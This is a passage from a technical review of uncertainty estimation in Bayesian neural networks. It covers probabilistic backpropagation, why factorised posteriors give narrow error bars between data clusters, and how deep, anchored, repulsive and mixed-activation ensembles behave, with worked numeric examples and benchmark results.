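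| Dataset | PBP, random | PBP, active | HMC, random | HMC, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 6.72 | 5.48 | 5.75 | 5.16 |
| Energy | 3.74 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Power plant | 5.31 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.80 |
| Yacht | 5.39 | 4.06 | 4.64 | 3.21 |

Active choice improved PBP and HMC on the same four datasets. A Laplace approximation that ignored correlations between weights gained almost nothing from active choice, and an older EP method gained clearly only on the power plant data. But on the concrete data, active choice raised HMC's error from 10.6 to 11.5.

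The results are good evidence that PBP's variances rank inputs usefully. They don't show whether the error bars have the right width, because dividing every function variance by 40 would not change the ranking or the choices based on it.

### What a random split can test

The main evaluation could not reveal error bars that are too narrow outside the data either, because it tested on a random tenth of a dataset. Those test points come from the same region as the rest, and are typically no farther from the training points than the training points are from each other. Lawal and colleagues likewise argue that in engineering regression benchmarks, a random split makes training and test points exchangeable, so it measures calibration only within the training distribution.

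Even over-counting the data is hard to detect with a random split. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the correct function variance at a typical test input is 0.04. If over-counting divides the function variance by 40, the total variance falls from 1.04 to 1.001, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.0004 nats. At an input ten times as far from the origin, the correct function variance would be about 4. The same mistake there reduces the total from 5 to 1.1 and lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 1 nat per point.

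Hernández-Lobato and Adams also plotted PBP's predictions on a small cubic regression problem, including a region outside the training data, but they did not measure how accurate the error bars were there.

### What later work kept and replaced

The regression experiment may be the most lasting part of the 2015 paper. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) calls it one of the most popular ways to compare such methods. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (November 2026) still used 20 random 90/10 splits of eight of the experiment's datasets.

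Later work has also reused the forward pass of probabilistic backpropagation. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) sends Gaussians through the layers once, instead of running the network many times with randomly sampled weights for each prediction. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) computes the means and variances after each activation more accurately. Some error remains because the product of a random weight and a random input is not Gaussian.

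How much this matters depends on where the test input lies. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* trained a network on 30 points from a sine wave with no data between −1 and 1, then computed predictions from the same weight distributions in several ways. Two methods that match Gaussians layer by layer agreed with random sampling where there were data, but gave error bars too narrow in the gap. PBP makes the same kind of approximation, so its forward pass may narrow the error bars, on top of any error in the weight distributions.

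Variational inference has largely replaced PBP's way of training. It adjusts the means and variances to maximise a fixed objective that counts each data point once, however many passes the optimiser makes. In the one-weight example, the optimum is N(0.5, 0.5), and further passes would not change it. The 2026 comparison covers eight methods, including variational inference, dropout and an ensemble of five networks, but not PBP.

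The newer methods do not always score better than PBP did in 2015. On the yacht data, Bayes by Backprop, a common form of variational inference, had a log-likelihood of −2.36, worse than PBP's −1.63, while the ensemble reached +0.04. Bayes by Backprop beat PBP's 2015 scores on five of the eight datasets. These comparisons are rough, because the 2026 networks had two hidden layers and a noise variance that depended on the input.

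*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original idea. Its method also gives each weight an independent Gaussian and makes one forward and one backward sweep per training point, with no learning rate. To avoid counting data twice, it stores one contribution to each weight per batch of data and replaces it on every pass. With 200 training points in batches of 20, it stores 10 contributions per weight, compared with 200 for full EP.

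In a test with one input, the training data ran from −2.5 to 1.5, and the error bars widened on both sides. Over 20 random starts, the median log-likelihood outside the range was −0.80, compared with −4.05 for an ordinary network. The true function was drawn from the method's own prior, which favours any Bayesian method. The error bars also widened outside the range in another test, where the data came from a wider network than the one being fitted. Both tests concern the region beyond the edge of the training data, where error bars can grow even with independent weights.

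## Why independent weights miss the uncertainty in a gap

Assuming that weights are independent distorts uncertainty estimates more in a gap between clusters of training data than beyond the edge of the data. For an error bar to be narrow at two clusters and wide between them, the posterior must contain many functions that agree at the clusters and differ in the middle. Moving from one such function to another involves changing several weights together so that their effects cancel at the clusters. A factorised posterior cannot represent these coordinated changes because its weights vary independently.

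### Changes that cancel at the data

Take a network with three fixed hidden features and uncertain output weights. The data lie at x = −1 and x = 1.

| x | ReLU(x + 2) | ReLU(2 − x) | ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the three output weights change by −3, 1 and 8. The function changes by −3 + 3 + 0 = 0 at one data point, x = −1, and by −9 + 1 + 8 = 0 at the other, x = 1, but by −6 + 2 = −4 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. If the weights vary under the posterior by this change times a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the function's standard deviation is 0 at both data points and 1 at x = 0.

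The weights now have marginal variances of 0.5625, 0.0625 and 4. A factorised posterior with the same variances omits the correlations between the weights, so the variance of the function is the sum of each weight's variance times its squared feature.

| Variance of the function | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change together | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent weights | 1.125 | 2.5 | 9.125 |

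Other choices of independent variances do not solve the problem. If the first two weights have variances s₁ and s₂, the function's variance is 4(s₁ + s₂) at 0, while its variances at the two data points add up to at least 10(s₁ + s₂). So if the standard deviation is at most 0.1 at each data point, it is at most 0.09 at 0.

Variational inference resolves this conflict in favour of the data. It chooses the factorised posterior q that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

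$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The sum measures how well q fits the training points. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p. Maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. This second divergence is large if q gives much probability to weights that the exact posterior rules out.

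Suppose each weight in the example has a prior variance of 1, and we observe the function once at −1 and once at 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The exact posterior is Gaussian, and the best factorised Gaussian gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weights were known. The table gives the resulting standard deviations of the function.

| Posterior | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
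|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Best factorised Gaussian | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The factorised error bar at 0 is about a fifth as wide as the exact one. More observations at −1 and 1 would shrink the factorised error bar towards zero, but the exact one would never fall below 0.46.

In a real network, the positions of the kinks are uncertain too. In an appendix to their paper on in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues used HMC to sample the weights of a network with two ReLU units, whose function had to pass through two points. The kinks moved from sample to sample, and the other weights adjusted to keep the function passing through both points. If the other weights cannot adjust, any uncertainty about a kink's position worsens the fit at the data.

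For a ReLU network trained on noisy sine data with two clusters, the posterior variance did not rise between the clusters when the hidden weights were fixed and the output weights were independent. It also did not rise when all the weights had independent distributions. The Bayesian last layer, whose output weights are correlated, had widened the error bar on the same data, so the independence of the output weights caused the failure.

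### Theorems for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that this failure is general. Their Theorem 1 concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, of any width, in which every weight and bias has its own independent Gaussian distribution. Let r be a point on the line segment between p and q. Then

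$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

if one of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The segment runs parallel to one input's axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and r is closer to this plane than p and q are.

With a single input, any two points on opposite sides of zero qualify. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at −1 and at 1, it is at most 0.14 anywhere between them. This limit follows from the form of the posterior alone, so changing the prior, training objective or optimiser cannot remove it. The limit also applies to PBP with one hidden layer, the design used in PBP's main evaluation.

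The proof splits the variance with the law of total variance, depending on whether it comes from the output weights or the hidden weights. Write a_j for the input to hidden unit j, v_j for its output weight and c for the output bias. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(v_j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j)^2\Big]+\mathrm{Var}(c)+\sum_j \mathbb{E}[v_j]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j)]$$

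The square of a ReLU is zero on one side and a parabola on the other, so it is convex, which means that between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so the first term cannot rise above the line joining its values at the edges of a gap. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain products of different features, some with negative signs, and these could lower the variance at the data while leaving it high in the gap.

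The last sum is not always convex. But along the lines the theorem covers, the variance of each unit's output grows with distance from zero on one side, and is at least as large there as at the same distance on the other side. So each unit's variance at r is at most its variance at whichever of p and q lies on that side. Summing these bounds over all the terms gives the theorem.

Theorem 2 concerns Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off each hidden unit at random, with a fixed probability, at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, and takes the spread over many runs as the function uncertainty. The hidden weights are fixed, so the last sum in the formula is zero. The variance is therefore convex over the whole input space, so on any line segment it is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

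Some versions of dropout also switch off inputs. The variance is then not always convex, but with one hidden layer, its value at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance at any set of points whose convex hull contains the origin. Foong and colleagues also proved a limit that holds at any depth. When a network's only input is off, its output is the same for every x. If this happens with probability p, and the standard deviation is below ε at two values of x, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). For p = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.26, so the network could not predict 0 at one value of x and 5 at another with a standard deviation below 0.1 at both.

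The theorems do not cover tanh, because the convexity argument requires the square of the activation to be convex. On the noisy sine, factorised variational inference with tanh units still gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Radial basis functions can behave differently, because each unit affects only a small region, so a change in the gap needs no compensation at the data.

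### Comparison with exact inference

A convex variance can be correct, as it is in exact inference for a straight line. It is a fault of the approximation only if the exact posterior of the same network widens in the gap.

Foong and colleagues tested this with two inputs and two clusters of training points, centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. As references for the exact posterior, they used 250,000 HMC samples and the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width. The two gave almost the same error bars, which were much wider near the origin than at the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference with independent weights gave error bars that were no wider between the clusters than at them. Since the model was the same, the approximations must have caused the difference.

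They also studied the practical effect in an active-learning experiment on the naval dataset, which has 14 inputs. The models started with five random training points, and each of the 50 steps added the point with the highest predictive variance, as in the earlier test of PBP. The table gives the test RMSE after the last step, averaged over 20 repetitions. The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the average has an RMSE of about 1.

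| Model and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Variational inference, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Variational inference, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

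Active learning cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. For variational inference in a network with one hidden layer, it raised the error more than sixfold, and the network learned almost nothing.

The choice of points explains the failure. The naval data form clusters at different distances from the origin, and clusters near the origin lie roughly between the others. Variational inference took no points from many clusters, including all those closest to the origin. At the end, its uncertainty was lowest at clusters near the origin that it had never sampled and highest at distant clusters that it had sampled heavily. With dropout, by contrast, uncertainty did not fall around the points already chosen, so the method kept selecting similar ones.

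Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the experiment does not show how common the failure is. PBP, which also uses independent weights, benefited from active learning on four other datasets. But the Gaussian process did well on the same naval data, so neither the data nor the model's assumptions caused the failure.

### The objection from depth

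Theorems 1 and 2 cover only one hidden layer, and most modern networks are deeper. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that depth can replace correlations between weights. Suppose two paths through a network share an uncertain weight a and then pass through separate weights b₁ and b₂. Even if all three weights are independent, the paths' overall effects, ab₁ and ab₂, are correlated because both change when a changes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in a network without activation functions, three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of entries in the overall weight matrix.

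Foong and colleagues proved an even more favourable result for depth in their Theorem 3. A wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance on a bounded region. This holds for independent Gaussian weights and for dropout that never drops the inputs.

The construction for Gaussian weights needs only two units in the second hidden layer. One computes the desired mean, up to a constant, and its output weight is fixed almost exactly at 1. The other computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. For the gap between −1 and 1, this second unit can compute ReLU(1 − |x|), since the first layer can supply |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The function's standard deviation is then 0 at both data points and 1 at x = 0. Throughout the gap, it matches the standard deviation in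 the example with three correlated weights, but here only one weight is uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues extend the result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at each input. They also note that Theorem 1 covers only certain lines, so it may no longer apply if the data are moved or rotated. For a box centred on the origin, the theorem bounds the variance inside by the sum of the variances at all the corners. With ten inputs, that sum has 1,024 terms and may be far too large to be a useful bound.

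Their experiments support the view that assuming independent weights does less harm in deeper networks. On a small two-class problem, they sampled the weights of networks with about 1,000 parameters using HMC, then fitted one Gaussian with correlations and one without to the samples. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse for shallow networks, but the difference shrank quickly with depth. On ImageNet, DenseNet-161 reached 78.6% accuracy with either a factorised or a correlated Gaussian, and the log-likelihoods were −0.86 and −0.83 respectively. This is good evidence for image classification, but the experiments did not measure error bars in a gap.

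### What training finds

Even if a suitable factorised posterior exists, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues repeated the two-cluster experiment with one to ten hidden layers. At 300 points on the line through both clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width Gaussian process by that of each approximation. Between the clusters, variational inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Adding layers did not help. With a narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in deeper networks.

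In another test they placed two clusters at random in a space with five inputs, so the line between them need not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1. The error bars were again too narrow in the gap, with either one or three hidden layers. This weakens the objection about moved and rotated data, at least for small problems.

Poor optimisation could have explained these results, so they started training from a good solution. They first fitted the mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers to those of the Gaussian process, including the wide error bar in the gap. They then shifted gradually from this target to the ELBO, and trained for another 100,000 steps on the ELBO alone. The error bar in the gap became narrow again, so the ELBO itself is at least partly the cause.

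The two terms of the ELBO suggest why independent weights miss the uncertainty in a gap. The sum covers only the training points, so a wide error bar in the gap adds nothing to it. The KL term measures how far the distribution over weights is from the prior, and the construction in Theorem 3 makes this term large because it fixes nearly all the weights. Under a prior with variance 1, narrowing a single weight to a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the small variances their proof requires may give a very low ELBO, so variational inference may not find such a solution.

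They did obtain a wider error bar in a gap, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and 1,500 points from a sine wave in two clusters. But they used a temperature of 65, after trying values between 0.1 and 100. The temperature sets the balance between prior and data, and a value of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Even at 65, the error bar widened less than with HMC. They reported one training run, which is enough to show that such solutions are possible but gives little evidence of how often training reaches them.

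Very wide networks have a different problem. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied factorised posteriors for networks with tanh or another odd activation function, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a). They proved that for any depth and any fixed dataset, the predictive distribution of the best factorised posterior approaches that of the prior as the width grows. (The result leaves out the output bias, which only shifts the function by a constant.)

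For one input and one hidden layer of M units, they show that the mean prediction at x can differ from the prior mean by at most

$$\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Moving the mean by 1 at x = 1 therefore requires a KL term of at least 106 nats with 10,000 units and about 1,060 with a million. The gain from fitting a given dataset is limited, so for a wide enough network the best factorised posterior does not fit the data. The error bars are then wide everywhere, including at the training points.

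Coker and colleagues note that their bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary width, but their experiments showed the effect at much smaller widths than the bounds require. With two training targets of −1 and 1, the mean prediction of networks with more than 1,000 tanh units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior mean. The theorem does not extend to ReLU, and they constructed a dataset that a very wide ReLU network still fits. On all the datasets they tried, though, wider ReLU networks fitted the data less well.

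For regression with few inputs, where researchers have compared the error bars directly with those from exact inference, this evidence favours the critics of independent weights. No such comparison is available for large networks with many inputs, and the support for independent weights there comes from classification scores.

### Posteriors with correlated weights

Storing every correlation is impractical in a large network. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes each weight matrix as a product ABᵀ of two narrow matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Weights that share an entry of A or B are correlated. With 15 columns in each narrow matrix, a layer that connects 100 units to 100 others needs only 6,000 means and variances, compared with 20,000 for an ordinary factorised posterior. The example with three output weights fits this form because its random step is a fixed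 column (−3, 1, 8) times one random number.

The last layer seems to be the best place to keep correlations between weights. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) tests gap uncertainty for two methods that learn from a single pass through the data. One, HiLoFi, keeps all the correlations in the last layer and a compressed version of those in the hidden layers. The other compresses the correlations of the whole network, and its error bar showed some widening in the gap only when it stored about three times as many numbers as HiLoFi. This agrees with the proof of Theorem 1, where the first term is convex because the output weights are independent.

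### Posteriors over functions

Some methods approximate the posterior over functions instead of weights. This doesn't automatically remove the problem, because many of them still represent functions through a network with independent weights. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) describes one that approximates the network by a linear function of its weights, as linearised Laplace does, but keeps only a variance for each weight. The function's variance is then a sum of squared gradients times weight variances, with no negative terms to cancel the positive ones at the data.

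The KL divergence also causes difficulties in function space, where it is infinite from a network's posterior to a typical Gaussian process prior. A network with 151 weights can produce only a family of functions with 151 adjustable numbers, and the prior gives that family zero probability. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) explains this problem and avoids it by adding a penalty on the functions to the usual objective for weights, but its method keeps independent Gaussian weights.

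Other methods replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) does this for Gaussian distributions over functions. On the data with two inputs and two clusters, the method's error bars widened between the clusters, where the error bars from factorised variational inference and dropout had stayed narrow.

Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, avoid the need for cancelling weight changes by building each posterior function from a function g drawn from the prior:

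$$f(x)=g(x)+\Psi(x)\left[u-g(Z)\right]$$

Z is a small set of chosen inputs, and u holds the function's new values at those inputs. Training adjusts the distribution of u. The factor Ψ(x) spreads the correction to other inputs according to how strongly the prior relates them to Z. For example, suppose the prior is a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−d²/2), the only chosen input is 0, and u has a standard deviation of 0.1. The function's standard deviation is then 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.99 at x = 2, where the correction barely changes the prior draw. The KL term involves only the distribution of u, so it stays finite and easy to compute.

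The prior can be a Bayesian neural network, because the method only needs to draw functions from it. Ortega and colleagues report that the method is broadly competitive with existing methods on regression, classification and forecasting. The width of its error bar in a gap still depends on the chosen prior, as it does under exact inference.

Even with correlated weights and a good prior, a single Gaussian approximation to the posterior may not capture the uncertainty in a gap. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, calculated the exact predictive distribution for networks whose hidden weights can take only a discrete set of values. This distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, and different sets of hidden weights that fit the training data well can produce separate peaks. If two equally probable sets predict −1 and 1 in a gap, a Gaussian with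 the correct mean and variance has its peak at 0, which neither set predicts.

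## Ensembles and the disagreement of their members

A deep ensemble can represent such peaks separately, because each member is a complete network with its own weights. The method doesn't require a prior or an approximate posterior. Several networks are trained separately on the same data, and the differences between their predictions serve as the function uncertainty.

### The method

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build an ensemble in four steps.

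1. Give each network two outputs, a mean and a variance, and add a small constant such as 0.000001 to the variance for numerical stability.
2. Start each network from different random weights. They recommend five networks.
3. Train each network on all the data, in its own random order, with the Gaussian loss for mean and variance outputs.
4. At each test input, combine the M predictions into one distribution.

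Finally, they treat the ensemble as an equal mixture of M Gaussians and replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The variance follows from the law of total variance, as in the earlier calculation with five models. A single Gaussian makes intervals easy to compute, but it merges any separate peaks in the mixture into one broad peak.

Adversarial training, an optional step, adds a shifted copy of each training point. Each input moves by 1% of its range in whichever direction raises the loss, and the target stays the same. This discourages sharp changes in the predictions close to the data, and it helped on some datasets.

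The members differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which gives each network its own sample of N points, drawn with replacement from the N available. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct points, and the results were worse.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2017) tested five-member ensembles on the ten datasets that Hernández-Lobato and Adams had used for probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), following the same protocol. The ensemble had a higher log-likelihood than PBP on every dataset, by between 0.03 nats on wine and 1.90 nats on naval. Its RMSE was higher than PBP's on five of them, including yacht (1.58 compared with 1.02). Some of the gain in log-likelihood may come from the networks predicting a variance for each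 input, since PBP assumes the same noise everywhere. The train-test splits were random, so these scores apply only inside the training range.

### When disagreement grows with distance

Training pushes the members to agree only at the training inputs. Far enough beyond them, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line, so the spread between members eventually grows in proportion to the distance if their slopes differ. This growth may still be far too slow to reflect their actual error.

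An ensemble could have two members, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which approximated the half wave sin(πx/2) between 0 and 2, and 1.1 times that function, which fits the half wave at least as closely. Both equal 0 at x = 2 and then fall, with slopes −1 and −1.1. At x = 10, they predict −8 and −8.8, which have an average of −8.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The sine is 0 there, so the error of the average is 21 times the standard deviation.

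At a distance d beyond the edge of the training range, the members' predictions have a mean of −1.05d and a standard deviation of 0.05d. Wherever the sine returns to 0, the error is therefore 21 standard deviations. To bring it within two, the members' slopes would need a standard deviation of about 0.5. Good training tends to make the slopes more alike, because data near x = 2 largely fix the slope there.

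For any set of members, the average squared error of the individual predictions equals the squared error of their average plus the variance between them. In the example, this is 70.72 = 70.56 + 0.16. The spread measures only the 0.16. The other 70.56 is error the members share because they have the same architecture and data. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not reveal the shared error.

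With tanh units, the spread levels off. Near 0, tanh(x) and 2·tanh(x/2) both closely fit the target y = x. At x = 10 they are almost exactly 1 and 2, so the spread is 0.5, while the error of their average is 8.5. At x = 100, the spread is still 0.5, but the error is 98.5. The spread can also fall if the second network has another unit that lowers its output by 1 from around x = 5 onward and has almost no effect near 0. The spread is then about 0.4 at x = 3 and almost zero at x = 10, where both members predict about 1.

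Large networks may disagree even less. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, cite evidence that an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network as the number of weights grows. They attribute this to larger networks depending less on their initial weights.

A test on car designs shows shared error among ensemble members. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks on fastback cars to predict air pressure and friction on the surface, then tested them on estate cars. The pressure error was 1.346 times as large as on fastbacks, but the spread of the networks' predictions was only 1.108 times as large. On estate cars, averaging the five networks lowered the relative pressure error only to 0.280, from 0.304 for the first network alone. The drag error stayed at about 10%, so most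 of the error was common to the members.

The spread was still useful for detecting unfamiliar cars. When an estate car was paired with a fastback, the estate car had the larger average spread 88% of the time. For notchbacks, whose shape is closer to a fastback, this fell to 56%, little better than chance. Tangsali and colleagues point out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. They also estimate that, under idealised assumptions, a standard deviation calculated from five members has a sampling error of about 35%.

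### Spread that levels off or falls: a study of carbon

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, examined how ensembles behave much farther from the training data. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, replacing a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The dataset held 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene, with energies and forces computed quantum-mechanically. Each network had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units and was trained on a random 90% of the data.

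They compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 models:

- Random initialisation used different starting weights, as in a deep ensemble, but without a variance output.
- Bootstrap used a resampled training set for each model.
- Dropout used different random masks on one trained network.
- Snapshot used weights saved every 100 passes through the data, late in a single training run.

On the held-out 10%, the energy errors ranged from 6.2 to 9.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, close to those on the training data. The spreads were mostly similar in size to the errors. The bootstrap was often overconfident, probably because many arrangements were successive frames of the same simulation, so resampling changed the data little.

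To test extrapolation, Kurniawan and colleagues stretched and compressed each crystal and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. Near the natural size of graphene and graphite, the reference values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. As the strain grew, the ensemble's spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three crystals, although it took strains of up to 20% to appear in graphene and graphite.

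The predictions for diamond were worse. Most reference values lay outside the error bars, and under tension the predicted energy flattened where the true energy rises. The training data included diamond, but the atomic surroundings in the strained crystals hardly overlapped with those in the training data.

One possible explanation is that tanh units level off far from the data, as in the example with two members. Kurniawan and colleagues tested this by examining the last hidden layer of the graphene networks. At a lattice parameter (the size of the crystal's repeating unit) of 2.0 ångströms, where the spread was low, the units' outputs were close to −1 or 1. At 2.3 ångströms, where the spread was higher, the outputs were more varied. They consider the explanation incomplete because the outputs were also close to −1 or 1 near the crystal's natural size, inside the training range. This counterexample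 seems weak, because training makes the members agree there whatever their units' outputs are. A better test would be to train the same ensembles with another activation function, which Kurniawan and colleagues leave to future work.

Ensembles of SchNet, a graph neural network, trained on the same data were also overconfident, and in some cases their spread levelled off, so the problem is not specific to one architecture. Another suggested explanation is that the networks have too little information far from the data to produce different predictions, but the study did not test this directly.

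Raising the dropout rate from 10% widened the error bars for diamond under tension but had little effect under compression. At 80% dropout, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. Rescaling the spread by a constant would not solve the problem either, because a spread that falls would still fall after rescaling.

### Anchored ensembles

The starting weights affect how much the members of an ensemble disagree outside the training data. A weight that affects no training prediction receives no gradient and keeps its random starting value, so the disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, which is usually chosen to make training easier. The common penalty on large weights removes this source of disagreement by pulling such weights to zero in every member.

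Anchored ensembles, from Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pull each member towards its own random point instead. Member j draws an anchor a from the prior, one value for each weight, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(y_n-f(x_n)\right)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\left(w_i-a_i\right)^2$$

where σ² is the noise variance and s_i² the prior variance of weight i. Their online demonstration, *Bayesian Ensembles*, lets a user compare this loss with the usual ones for five small networks.

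In the one-weight model used to illustrate PBP, which had the prior N(0, 1), a member with anchor a ends at w = (1 + a)/2. Over many members, the weights have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The exact posterior was N(0.5, 0.5), so the ensemble has the correct mean but only half the correct variance.

In this linear case, drawing the anchors from a wider distribution, with variance 2, would give the exact posterior. In general, with Gaussian distributions, the anchors need the covariance

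$$S+S\,\Lambda\,S$$

where S is the prior covariance and Λ is the precision that the data alone give to the weights. Nobody knows Λ in advance for a real network, so Pearce and colleagues use S alone. They prove that the ensemble then has the right mean but generally too small a variance for each weight.

The variance is exact for a weight that the data do not affect, because each member keeps its anchor value. It is also exact when weights can change together over the whole width of the prior without altering any training prediction. These are the changes that a factorised posterior misses in a gap. The table repeats the earlier example, with three output weights and one observation each at −1 and 1, and adds an anchored ensemble with many members.

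| Standard deviation of the function | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Best factorised Gaussian | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.004 | 0.46 | 0.004 |

The anchored ensemble's standard deviation is almost exact in the gap. It is much too small at the data, but the noise standard deviation of 0.1 hides most of that error. The same error matters more beyond the edge of the data when the data determine all the weights. For the straight line fitted to 20 observations, the exact standard deviation at x = 10 was 0.22, while an anchored ensemble would give 0.005.

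On the Boston housing data, Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with the Gaussian process that ReLU networks approach as they widen. The difference shrank as they added units and members, but some remained with 40 networks of 1,024 units. On the standard random splits, anchored ensembles scored higher than deep ensembles on datasets with little noise, such as energy (−0.96 nats against −1.38) and yacht (−0.37 against −1.18). Deep ensembles, which also predict the noise, scored higher on several others, such as the song data (−3.35 against −3.60). Far from the data, the error bars of anchored ensembles depend on the chosen prior, as they do under exact inference.

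### Repulsive ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin add a force that pushes the members of an ensemble apart during training. At each step, member i moves in the direction

$$\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)},\qquad k(w,w')=e^{-\lVert w-w'\rVert^2/h}$$

The first term moves the members towards probable weights. The fraction estimates where the members are crowded, and subtracting it pushes them away from those regions. With infinitely many members, this estimate becomes exact, and the two terms cancel when the members are distributed like the posterior.

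With few members, the result can be far from the posterior. If two members follow this rule in the one-weight model, they settle on either side of 0.5, at a distance from it that depends on the kernel width h. This distance is at most about 0.37, whereas the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. If h is 1 or more, both members end at 0.5.

Distance between weights is a poor measure of disagreement in a network, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also developed a version in which the kernel compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression with two clusters of data, ordinary ensembles and the version that separates weights were overconfident in the gap, while the version that separates outputs came close to HMC. This version pushes the members' outputs apart only at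 the training inputs, so the result depends on those differences carrying over into the gap.

The evidence from images is mixed. Among ensembles trained on pictures of clothing, the best of those that separate their members' outputs gave a handwritten digit more uncertainty than a picture of clothing 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary ensemble. In a similar test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the ordinary ensemble did better, at 84.3% compared with about 79%. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists other versions, which separate the members' internal features or the gradients of their outputs with respect to the inputs.

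### Mixed activation functions

Members with the same activation function extrapolate in the same way, so another remedy is to give each member a different one. In *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023) chose the members' activations from seven functions. Tanh, softsign and the error function level off on both sides, while GELU, Swish, SELU and the linear function continue as a straight line on at least one side. Each ensemble had five members, each with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained with the anchored loss.

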